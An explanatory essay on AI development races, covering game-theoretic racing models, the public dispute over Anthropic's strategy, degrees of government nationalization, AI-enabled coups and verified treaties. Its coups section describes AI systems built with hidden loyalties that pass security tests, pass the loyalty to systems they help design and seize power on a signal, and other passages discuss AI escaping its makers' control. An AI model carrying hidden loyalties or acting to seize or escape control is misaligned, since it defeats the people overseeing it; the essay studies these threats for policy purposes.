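Real developers make many safety decisions before anyone wins. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams choose in each round whether to follow precautions. They share the market in proportion to their speed, but customers may discover that a team is unsafe and refuse its products. If a careless team is twice as fast as a careful one, it gets two-thirds of the market instead of half. With a 30% chance of exposure, its average share falls to about 47%, so on this measure it does better by being careful. Outsiders who can detect carelessness may therefore make a race safer, even if knowledge of rivals' capabilities makes it more dangerous.

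Other models apply the idea to states. They include *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), and *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Stafford and colleagues. In both models' worst cases, competition destroys most of the value that careful development would have preserved.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tries to separate the causes of racing. In Gan's model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. The dangerous period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. If they survive, one lab wins a commercial prize, and labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win it. The losers keep their businesses, so this race is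 less all-or-nothing than the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Situation | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs, prize twice as sensitive to speed | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs, prize half as sensitive to speed | 29 months | 49% |
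| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an input that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures are not forecasts. The comparisons between rows are more useful, though they also depend on the model's assumptions. A lab that slows down alone removes only its own third of the danger and lowers its chance of winning. A rule that applies to all three labs reduces the danger from each and leaves their chances of winning equal.

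Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% would lower the risk only to about 54%, because the labs would respond by racing faster.

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous as speed becomes more important to winning, even though the prize is only commercial leadership. Speed might matter far more if whoever finished first could rule the world, so seeking dominance could make the race more dangerous still.

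A high risk can also discourage racing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster relative to their profits prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop too. If they cannot easily tell whether a rival has stopped, they may fall into a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the other will give up first. Ignorance is therefore not helpful here as it was in the older model, when what firms don't know is whether their rivals are keeping their word. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could even drive countries toward a moratorium on superintelligence.

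*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that losing ground pushed players toward unsafe choices. A laboratory game is a poor substitute for a decision that could kill the person making it, but the result suggests that a leader who pulls away may make the others less careful.

### When a lead becomes dominance

A team can win the race without ruling the world. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, introduced earlier, the leading AI ends up alone if it can attack before its follower has a defence ready:

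attack time < lag time + defence time

In the model, both AIs take the same time to become powerful, so that time cancels out, and faster progress matters only if it changes the other three quantities. If the lead is longer than the attack time, the leader is certain to dominate, however quickly the follower could build a defence. A single power is therefore likely if attacks take days and leads last months. If the follower can attack as well, it wins only if its lag plus its own attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time.

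This creates a difficulty for a leader that hopes to use its lead to be careful. Suppose a follower is six months behind, an attack takes four months to prepare, and a defence takes one. The leader can dominate because its attack would be ready in four months, while the follower's defence would take seven. If the leader first stops for four months of safety work while the follower keeps going, the lag shrinks to two months. The follower's defence would then be ready three months after the pause, a month before the leader's attack, so the follower survives. In this example the leader can spend just under three months on safety before it loses its chance of dominance.

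Daniel might welcome this, because a pause that makes the leader's AI safer can also preserve a second power. But if he expected the follower's AI to be badly misaligned and able to kill everyone, he might want the leader to stay far enough ahead to stop that AI.

### The case for racing

The best argument for racing is that someone reckless might otherwise reach superintelligence first. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, would prefer a long global pause but wants a backup plan in case governments don't agree to one. In that plan, the companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead as they can and stop just short of superintelligence. They then "burn the lead", using the time gained to make their AI safe, and release it just before a careless rival would overtake them.

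The plan works best with a large lead that comes late. Researchers could then study AI systems that were almost superintelligent and use them to help. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race cannot be stopped.

Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar point about timing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to show most of the relevant dangers. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

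A rough calculation shows when a careful developer should race. Suppose its AI would have a 10% chance of causing extinction, and a careless rival's 40%. If the careful developer holds back, it has a 30% chance of winning, and the overall risk of extinction is 31%. If it races, its chance of winning rises to 60% and the overall risk falls to 22%. In this example, racing makes humanity safer as long as it adds less than nine percentage points to each AI's chance of causing extinction.

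It could easily add more than that. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would leave less time for alignment research, draw money and people away from it, and make the two sides less willing to cooperate on safety. Officials might come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed worse. The careful developer's 10% is also the estimate most likely to be biased, because the developer usually makes it.

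### How much lead there may be to spend

A careful developer can use its lead to slow down only if it has one. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month to use this way, far less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. A month could still be valuable if AI systems were doing most of the research, but it would leave little time to notice a mistake and start again. On this estimate, Anthropic could get a year only by persuading its rivals to slow down too. Amodei proposes such coordination and argues that it could provide the time without giving up the United States' lead in AI.

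A one-month lead would bring dominance only if preparing an attack took less than a month longer than preparing a defence. It would also bring little commercial advantage. In Gan's model, a one-month head start over two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 35%.

### Why the reasons for racing may be reasons not to

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence usually assume that the first one would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that a country would have to get past three dangers to win the race.

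The first danger is war. Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could retaliate. A superintelligence that could disable an enemy's nuclear weapons would remove that protection, so China or Russia might see an American project to build one as a threat to its survival. Either might attack data centers or chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

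Better security would not solve this problem. It could protect the project's lead by stopping rivals from stealing its research, but that would give them more reason to attack. Hiding the whole project would be difficult, because other governments could watch its construction sites, energy use and supply chains. Soviet spies obtained secrets even from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

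Rivals might hold back from attacking if they thought they could win the race themselves, but the race would then be too close for anyone to have a lead to use for safety work. This is a serious problem for the plan to use a lead that way, because a larger lead gives rivals more reason to attack.

A country that avoided war could still lose control of its AI, because a system that could defeat every military on Earth could also defeat its makers. The system would have to overtake all other AIs before anyone could respond, so its abilities would probably improve extremely quickly. Its developers would then have very little time to check whether their safety methods still worked.

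Winning could also destroy what the country was trying to protect, because the few people in charge of the AI could use it to stage a coup. They would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and they would have built the system quickly and in secret, with little public oversight. Ruth has particular reason to worry about this, since a coup could produce the unchecked ruler she fears.

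Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a *trust dilemma*, where each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state's payoff is 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back with probability q gets 10q on average by holding back and 1 + q by racing. Holding back is better if q is above 1/9 (about 11%), so a state needs only a little trust to do so.

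The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would not race before it was better off not racing itself. If it were worth 11, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the states would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who expects little danger of war and thinks superintelligence will be easy to control might set the value that high.

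The argument also concerns a race for sudden military dominance, and Katzke and Futerman do not object to a country seeking a general lead in technology. If AI's advantages come gradually and spread through the economy, other countries can probably keep up.

Even with no deal available, the choice that best protects a nation can be worse for humanity's survival. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, which would put human survival at stake. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, leading to either Chinese dominance or loss of control. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control will build the AI and accept the 10% risk.

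Daniel would calculate the risk differently. If the Chinese system also had a 10% chance of escaping control, holding back would lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 2%. The physicist Arthur Compton took a similar view when scientists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Ruth might disagree if she expected the slavery to involve endless extreme suffering.

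### Sabotage and preventive attack

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world with AI. They call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might start by secretly corrupting a rival's training runs and escalate to bombing its data centers. They hope the threat of sabotage will deter anyone from trying to dominate.

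Suppose a state values its independence at 100 and rule by its rival at 0. An attack would harm the state by 25 points and have a 70% chance of stopping the rival's project. Attacking is then worthwhile if the state thinks the project would otherwise have more than about a 36% chance of succeeding. Powell described this danger of shifting power, in which a state attacks because it expects to be too weak to resist later.

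A state's decision to attack a rival's AI project depends on what it believes about the project, so a leader that exaggerates its progress to impress investors or voters could provoke an attack on a project that was going to fail. A state could also mistake an ordinary commercial data center for part of a bid for dominance. Reliable information about a rival's progress could prevent an unnecessary war, even though such information makes teams less careful in *Racing to the Precipice*.

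Sabotage appeals to Daniel because, if it stays limited, it can delay a dangerous AI and stop one country from dominating without killing many people. Ruth would worry more about the threats that come with it, since powers that constantly threaten each other's most important systems are close to the conflict she wants to avoid.

### The dispute over Anthropic

In November 2026 the argument over developers that race to build AI while trying to be careful became a public dispute about Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and presents itself as unusually concerned with safety. On November 18, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a protest called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic warns of AI that could improve itself and escape human control, "yet races to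 build it first", and that it has quietly weakened its safety pledges.

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter, more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories include both Nate Soares, who wants to back off from superintelligence altogether, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting technology to advance faster.

Anthropic's defense is that a company at the frontier can improve the whole industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they compete with it for staff. Amodei asks new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in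 the practice.

Amodei admits that this strategy involves a conflict, because being in the lead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the field. He says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and he proposes laws to limit the speed of development. He also says that stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

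In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, former Anthropic employee Zarkesh (2026) says this reasoning has made the race worse. Zarkesh says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on AI capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see faster progress toward self-improving AI as desirable. People who believe their company is the most responsible can always find an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. They also have a reason to think badly of their competitors, because racing is harder to justify when the others seem trustworthy.

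Zarkesh believes Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, pressuring OpenAI and Google, and giving Chinese developers better models to learn from. But in the letter, Zarkesh also credits the company with real sacrifices, such as delaying the training of its next frontier model and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it can be right to build something that threatens everyone's life on the grounds that others would build it less safely. Soares argues that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) is more critical of this defense and says that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should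 normally stop and urge others to stop too.

CA23 considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed but lists several points in its favor, including that commercial success brings influence over policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

The evidence about Anthropic's overall effect comes mostly from people who have worked there or who already had strong views about it. Nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without it. Gan's model partly supports both sides. In it, when one lab slows to the pace of a common rule, its rivals slow only partway, so stopping alone achieves much less than a rule for everyone. But stopping alone still reduces the risk, and a company cannot assume that its rivals would take its place at full speed.

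The dispute would be easier to judge if Anthropic had to choose between its lead and a limit that applied to everyone. Zarkesh fears the company would find fault with any such limit, because every proposal will have real flaws and Anthropic may struggle to tell whether its objections come from those flaws or from its competitive interests. Accepting a workable limit that meant losing first place would be strong evidence that Anthropic wanted the lead for the sake of safety.

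## Nationalizing AI development

Governments can regulate AI companies, become their largest customers, buy shares in them or take them over, all without waiting for the companies to agree on a limit. Nationalization, broadly defined, covers any degree of government ownership or direction. Some supporters hope it will end the race between companies at home, while others hope it will win the race against foreign rivals, which may mean going faster. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the American left to expropriate the AI companies because their owners hold what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs, and that the United States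 should reject the current calls too.

### Five degrees of control

Laboratories in one country count as separate powers here only if each can refuse the others and can sometimes refuse the government.

| Degree | What the government does | Separate powers inside the country | Separate powers in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security rules | Sets standards for testing AI and protecting it from theft | No change | No change |
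| Contracts | Buys AI and attaches conditions | Usually no change | No change |
| Compulsory powers | Orders companies to do particular things | Fewer, while the orders last | No change |
| Part ownership | Holds shares in the companies | Fewer only if the shares bring control | No change |
| Merged national project | Puts all the leading laboratories under one authority | One | No change at first |

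None of these steps removes a foreign government, so the number of powers in the world falls only if the merged project comes to dominate everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers how that might happen without anyone planning it. If AI speeds up its own improvement enough, the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can) could become a world government in practice.

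In late 2026, American AI security rules are still mostly voluntary. The main one is *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. The order makes it national policy to promote AI by "working collaboratively with the private sector". Developers may let the government examine their most capable models before other partners receive them. Wang (2026), in *美发布新版人工智能行政令*, an article for China's military press, reports that an earlier draft set this early access at 90 days, that some in the industry pushed for 14, and that the White House settled on up to 30. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the order forbids treating this as a licensing requirement, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted that companies do not have to share information about their latest models. The administration has since finalized the framework for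 these previews, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

On September 29, executives from six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives all their reports. The accord has no legal force, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised this preference for working with the companies over regulating them.

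Contracts give a government more influence, but that influence has limits, as a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 the government labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

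The label rested on two separate legal grounds, and the courts have split. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep defense contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Anthropic remains a separate power because the Pentagon still cannot use the ruling to tell it how to build Claude, although it has lost business by refusing.

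A government with compulsory powers can give orders instead. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets an American president require companies to put government orders ahead of their other work. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticizes presidents of both parties for stretching the meaning of national defense to turn the law into an all-purpose economic tool. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The government also has other tools. In The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, a senior Pentagon official promises to use export controls, among other measures, against laboratories that do not cooperate with the government, a threat that makes cooperation only partly voluntary.

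Part ownership became a serious possibility in June 2026, when Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) noted how close this brought him to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) described a public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. Sanders wanted to go further, while Anthropic did not take part. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reported that in July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting 5% stakes in all the leading companies.

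An ordinary 5% stake would not let the government outvote the other shareholders, and it would give the government a financial reason not to slow the companies down. Any special rights attached to a stake matter more than its size. In 2021, a Chinese state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a board seat. *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) counts 40 companies in which the US government now owns stakes, and considers these purchases attempts to gain control, unlike past bailouts.

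China's formal rules are stricter than America's. Since August 2023, it has required many generative AI services offered to the public to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch, and it also restricts their political content. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot still compete with one another. Both countries have several leading laboratories, and both governments can put pressure on them without going nearly as far as merging them.

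### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for full nationalization in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to match human AI researchers by about 2027 and then to automate their work, which could soon produce superintelligence. A country that got it well before its rivals would gain an overwhelming military advantage. Aschenbrenner thought it absurd to leave such a weapon with startups, which could not keep Chinese spies from stealing it and whose executives had no democratic mandate to command it.

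He predicted that some kind of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028. The laboratories might become something like defense contractors, or agree under pressure to merge, with their best researchers moving to a secure site, so the government would not have to seize them. Elected leaders, courts and a military chain of command would then oversee the work. A secure project could also protect America's lead, and the country could use some of that lead to work on safety.

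Part of this forecast has held up. The government now treats advanced AI as a national security matter, and the June order gives security agencies a regular way to get early access. But the order relies on the companies' consent, and the Pentagon responded to its dispute with Anthropic by removing the company's models instead of taking control of them. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, so it is too early to call the prediction wrong.

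Critics who study international relations dispute several assumptions of what Aschenbrenner called "AGI realism", including that better technology wins wars. The American economy was more than a thousand times as large as Afghanistan's, yet the United States withdrew in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. Most wars are limited, and governments stop fighting when winning would take more than it is worth to them. This objection weakens the idea that every improvement in AI is militarily vital, but it applies much less to a system that could disable an enemy's nuclear weapons, the case that most concerned Aschenbrenner.

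The critics also argue that governments choose what to treat as a security threat. Governments could strictly control particular dangers, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or the unrestricted release of very capable models, without treating all AI progress as part of a contest with China. A broad security campaign might create the hostility it was meant to prepare for. Gibbons (2026) similarly argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy.

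Their most damaging objection is that China can keep catching up after the United States takes the lead if AI improves gradually, with no sharp line between very capable systems and superintelligence. The United States would then have to give up its dominance or use force to preserve it. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead so that his country could be careful, but constantly defending that lead by military means would leave little room for care. His plan therefore depends heavily on a sudden jump in capability, which would leave little time to test the AI.

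### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, is more even-handed. It comes from Forethought, a research organization that studies how the world might handle the arrival of very powerful AI. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they stress that they are very uncertain.

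A merger would clearly reduce racing between American companies. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still compete and the government could instead restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition also has some good effects. Rivals look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and try to make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

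The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the companies' computing power could speed up American development, and a larger lead would let the United States slow down later. But China might merge its own laboratories in response. Suppose American companies need 24 more months to build AGI and Chinese companies need 30, which gives the United States a six-month lead. A merger cuts the American time to 18 months and doubles the lead to 12. If China responds with a merger that cuts its own time to 22 months, the lead shrinks to four. The American merger would then have ended the domestic race, but the race with China would be closer and AGI would arrive six months sooner.

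The merger might not save time. A large government project could be bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to delay it, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A slower project might please Daniel if China didn't overtake it. But a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause when pausing mattered most.

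China could react even without a formal merger. Wang describes the June order's voluntary testing as an attempt to build an AI "military-industrial complex" and keep the government in control of how frontier models are used. The article shows how a rival can interpret even a loose arrangement as state control, though Wang is one writer in the military press and does not speak for Beijing.

A single project could be harder to steal from, because spies would have fewer systems to attack and the project could spend more on defending them, but it would also be a more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that better security would therefore stop weaker thieves, such as criminal groups, more reliably than it would stop China, which would have the skill and a greater motive to keep trying. The government could get some of the same benefit by providing or requiring strong security at several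 companies. A large enough merged project might also have more buildings and employees to protect than the separate companies had.

Another argument for merging is that it reduces the number of projects that could cause a disaster. Suppose three American projects and one Chinese project each have an independent 10% chance of building an AI that kills everyone. The chance that at least one does so is about 34%. If the American projects merge and nothing else changes, two projects remain and the chance falls to 19%. But if the merger intensifies the international race, both projects may take more risks. If the chance of disaster at each rises from 10% to 19%, the advantage of merging disappears. The argument also assumes that one failure is fatal, so it is weaker if other AIs could contain the one that failed.

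Hadshar and Davidson estimate the danger from misaligned AI at below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. They acknowledge that someone who thinks the danger is much greater could reasonably put more weight on it than on abuse of power. So Daniel might accept their whole description of a merger's effects and still reject their conclusion.

A merger may be avoidable, though some people support one because they think it is inevitable and want to design it well early on. Rising costs favor fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. If a laboratory automates its own research, a government could keep rivals from being left behind by making it sell them the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model that took a tenth as much effective computing power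 as its best one. Officials who want close involvement for security reasons can also get it through contracts.

A compromise would be to merge only the most dangerous stage of AI development. One public project would do the basic training and safety tests, then share its models with many private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. This would end the domestic race to train larger models but keep companies competing over applications. But the project would have to follow its own restrictions after it had become enormously powerful, and Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a plan that convincingly guarantees this. Separate companies risk losing customers to a rival if they cheat or hoard their best systems, but a monopoly would not face that risk.

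### How control of a project could become control of a country

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without the soldiers and officials whose cooperation tyrants need today. It focuses on systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

The simplest way to seize power with AI is to make it loyal to one leader. A president could gradually replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that follow the president's orders instead of the law. Each replacement might look like an efficiency measure. If the president then ordered the army to ignore an election result, there might be nobody left who could refuse.

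The head of an AI project could also build systems that seem to serve the public but are secretly loyal to the head. Military robots with a hidden loyalty might pass their security tests, enter service across the armed forces and then seize power on a signal. If AI had taken over most of the research, few humans would be reading the code of the next generation of systems, and an AI with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to the systems it helped design. The conspirator would then have to corrupt only one generation.

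The remaining method requires only exclusive access, not special loyalty. A few officials or executives might have superhuman help with weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking while everyone else used much weaker systems. They could use that help to win political contests, outmaneuver investigators and collect damaging secrets until they were powerful enough to take over openly. Ordinary secrecy rules could help them by keeping legislators and rival companies from learning what the best systems could do.

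Forethought's summary *AI-enabled coups* lists the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage one. A national project would put all three groups into one organization. Separate companies also carry a risk, because the head of a private laboratory could build a hidden loyalty into its models, which a government project might catch. Nationalization therefore reduces the risk of a coup by executives but increases the risk of one by the people who supervise them.

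Davidson and colleagues recommend that projects set rules against misuse, audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share their best models with several groups. They also want governments to oversee the laboratories more closely and to buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers. Buying from several suppliers is hard to combine with a full merger. If each supplier has a 5% chance of hiding a loyalty in its military AI, an army with one supplier has a 5% chance of being compromised. With three independent suppliers that each provide a third of the forces, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 0.7%, and those two would also have to serve the same conspirator. But using several suppliers works only if the loyal forces can defeat the disloyal ones. If a third of the forces were enough for a coup, three suppliers would be worse than one, because the chance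 that at least one was compromised would be about 14%.

### How Ruth and Daniel might judge a national project

| Effect of one national project | For Ruth | For Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Less domestic racing | Small gain, if haste leads companies to neglect digital minds | Gain, since fewer projects cut corners |
| Changed international racing | Loss if two armed governments threaten each other | Loss if rivals speed up, gain if a longer lead pays for safety work |
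| Better security against theft | Gain, since fewer cruel groups obtain powerful AI | Gain, since fewer groups can make deadly weapons |
| More room for abuse by rulers | Potentially decisive loss | Smaller loss, unless the ruler also loses control of the AI |
| Greater capacity to sign agreements | Gain if agreements prevent conflict | Gain if agreements limit dangerous AI |

For Ruth, much depends on whether national projects are a step toward one world power or a lasting arrangement. Suffering-focused people who mainly fear war and extortion might support a national project if they expected it to end the rivalry soon. Those who mainly fear a sadistic or fanatical ruler would see it as the most direct route to such a ruler. If the American and Chinese projects both survive, Ruth could face both dangers, because two governments could threaten each other with horrors and very few people would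 control each of them.

The figures from Ruth and Daniel's original disagreement show how sensitive her judgment is to small changes in the chance of a terrible future. Suppose that separate laboratories carry a 20% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of a terrible future, and that a merger would cut the chance of extinction to 16%. Daniel, who thinks the terrible future is as bad as a good future is good, would accept the merger even if it doubled the chance of the terrible future to 2%. Ruth thinks the terrible future is a hundred times as bad as that, so she would reject the merger if it raised the chance by more than about 0.04 percentage points. But if she thought the merger would lower that chance at all, by preventing a war for example, she would support it even more strongly than Daniel.

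No one can estimate these probabilities to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, so Ruth's decision would depend largely on which danger she found more plausible. She would have good reason to insist on safeguards against a coup before considering a merger.

People who put survival first disagree instead about whether a government would slow development down. Some believe a government could make a single laboratory stop and test its AI, while several companies would keep racing each other. Others expect the government to rush the laboratory because China has started its own project. In the earlier example with four attempts, they disagree about whether each remaining project's chance of disaster would rise above 19%.

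Daniel also has a reason to fear coups, even though a human dictator would probably want humanity to survive. A conspirator who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with weapons and could not ask many people to check its behavior, since they might expose the plot. If the AI had goals of its own, the coup could give it control that it would otherwise have struggled to get. Someone who feared misaligned AI might therefore oppose a project whose secrecy made a coup easier, even if they had no strong view about dictatorship.

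A national project could make it easier for a government to keep a promise to other countries. A president who controls the only advanced laboratory can order it to stop, without first passing a law or persuading several companies that their rivals will stop too. Two governments could also combine their projects, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* explores this option. But a government could restart its project just as easily, and foreign inspectors would probably find a secret military site harder to check than companies that sell their models to the public. Strong regulation of private laboratories might give a government enough authority to keep its promises, while leaving more people able to notice if it broke them.

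## Treaties, joint projects and agreed limits

Ruth wants one power because it could settle disputes and stop races. Two governments that obeyed enforceable rules could give her much of this without either conquering the other. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, expects competition between powers to eventually end in a singleton, either because one faction takes over the world or because the factions reach a stable agreement. Daniel likes agreements because they can end a race while leaving several governments in place.

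Rivals who would both gain from a deal may still doubt each other's promises, so an agreement needs a way to deal with cheating. The table shows how three kinds of agreement might do this, though actual proposals leave many of the details open.

| | Verified halt | Shared limit on capability | Multinational project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A coalition of governments | AI companies, or governments if they make the limit law | A board of member governments |
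| Who enforces | Inspectors who track chips, backed by each country's police and courts | Each company polices itself, unless regulators or auditors get access | Joint staff inside the project, and inspectors who look for rival projects |
| What happens to a cheater | Other members cut off its chips and trade, and might sabotage its data centers | Bad publicity if the limit is voluntary, fines or closure if it is law | It loses access to the project's AI, and the others try to shut down its own |

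### A verified halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty to stop work on superintelligence until it can proceed safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the number of arithmetic operations that anyone may use to train an AI, but people could keep using today's safe applications. Because the members would not trust one another, they would track AI chips and check how they were being used.

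Chips are convenient to inspect because training a leading model currently takes many thousands of advanced ones. But a limit on computing grows weaker as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^24 in four years.

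The draft also bans research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban would keep the limit effective for longer. Inspectors can count chips in a warehouse, but they would find the research ban much harder to enforce because a researcher can work out a better training method on paper.

The number of countries that a treaty would need to include will probably grow too. OpenAI expects advanced capabilities to spread beyond a few laboratories as models from around the world, including ones that anyone can download, approach the level of today's best. If each member of a treaty had an independent 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them complied would be about 90% with two members and about 36% with twenty.

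### How often inspectors must catch a cheat

Suppose a state gains 10 by breaking a treaty undetected and loses 40 if inspectors catch it. If they catch it with probability d, its expected gain from cheating is 10 × (1 − d) − 40 × d. This is negative when d is above 20%, so inspectors can deter the state even if they would miss most violations.

Now suppose that secretly building superintelligence could win the state the whole world, which it values at 1,000. With the same penalty, inspectors must catch it more than 96% of the time to deter it. In general, if G is the gain from undetected cheating and C is the loss from getting caught, the probability of detection, d, must be above G / (G + C).

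| Gain from undetected cheating | Cost of getting caught | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 100 | 40 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% |

Verification therefore matters more as the prize grows. Inspections that work well for an ordinary arms treaty could be almost useless for one about superintelligence. In the last row, a penalty a hundred times as large brings the requirement back down to 20%. But a penalty that severe might mean destroying the country, which the other members might be unwilling to do. Inspectors must also find the project before it succeeds, because a state that already controls the world can ignore the penalty.

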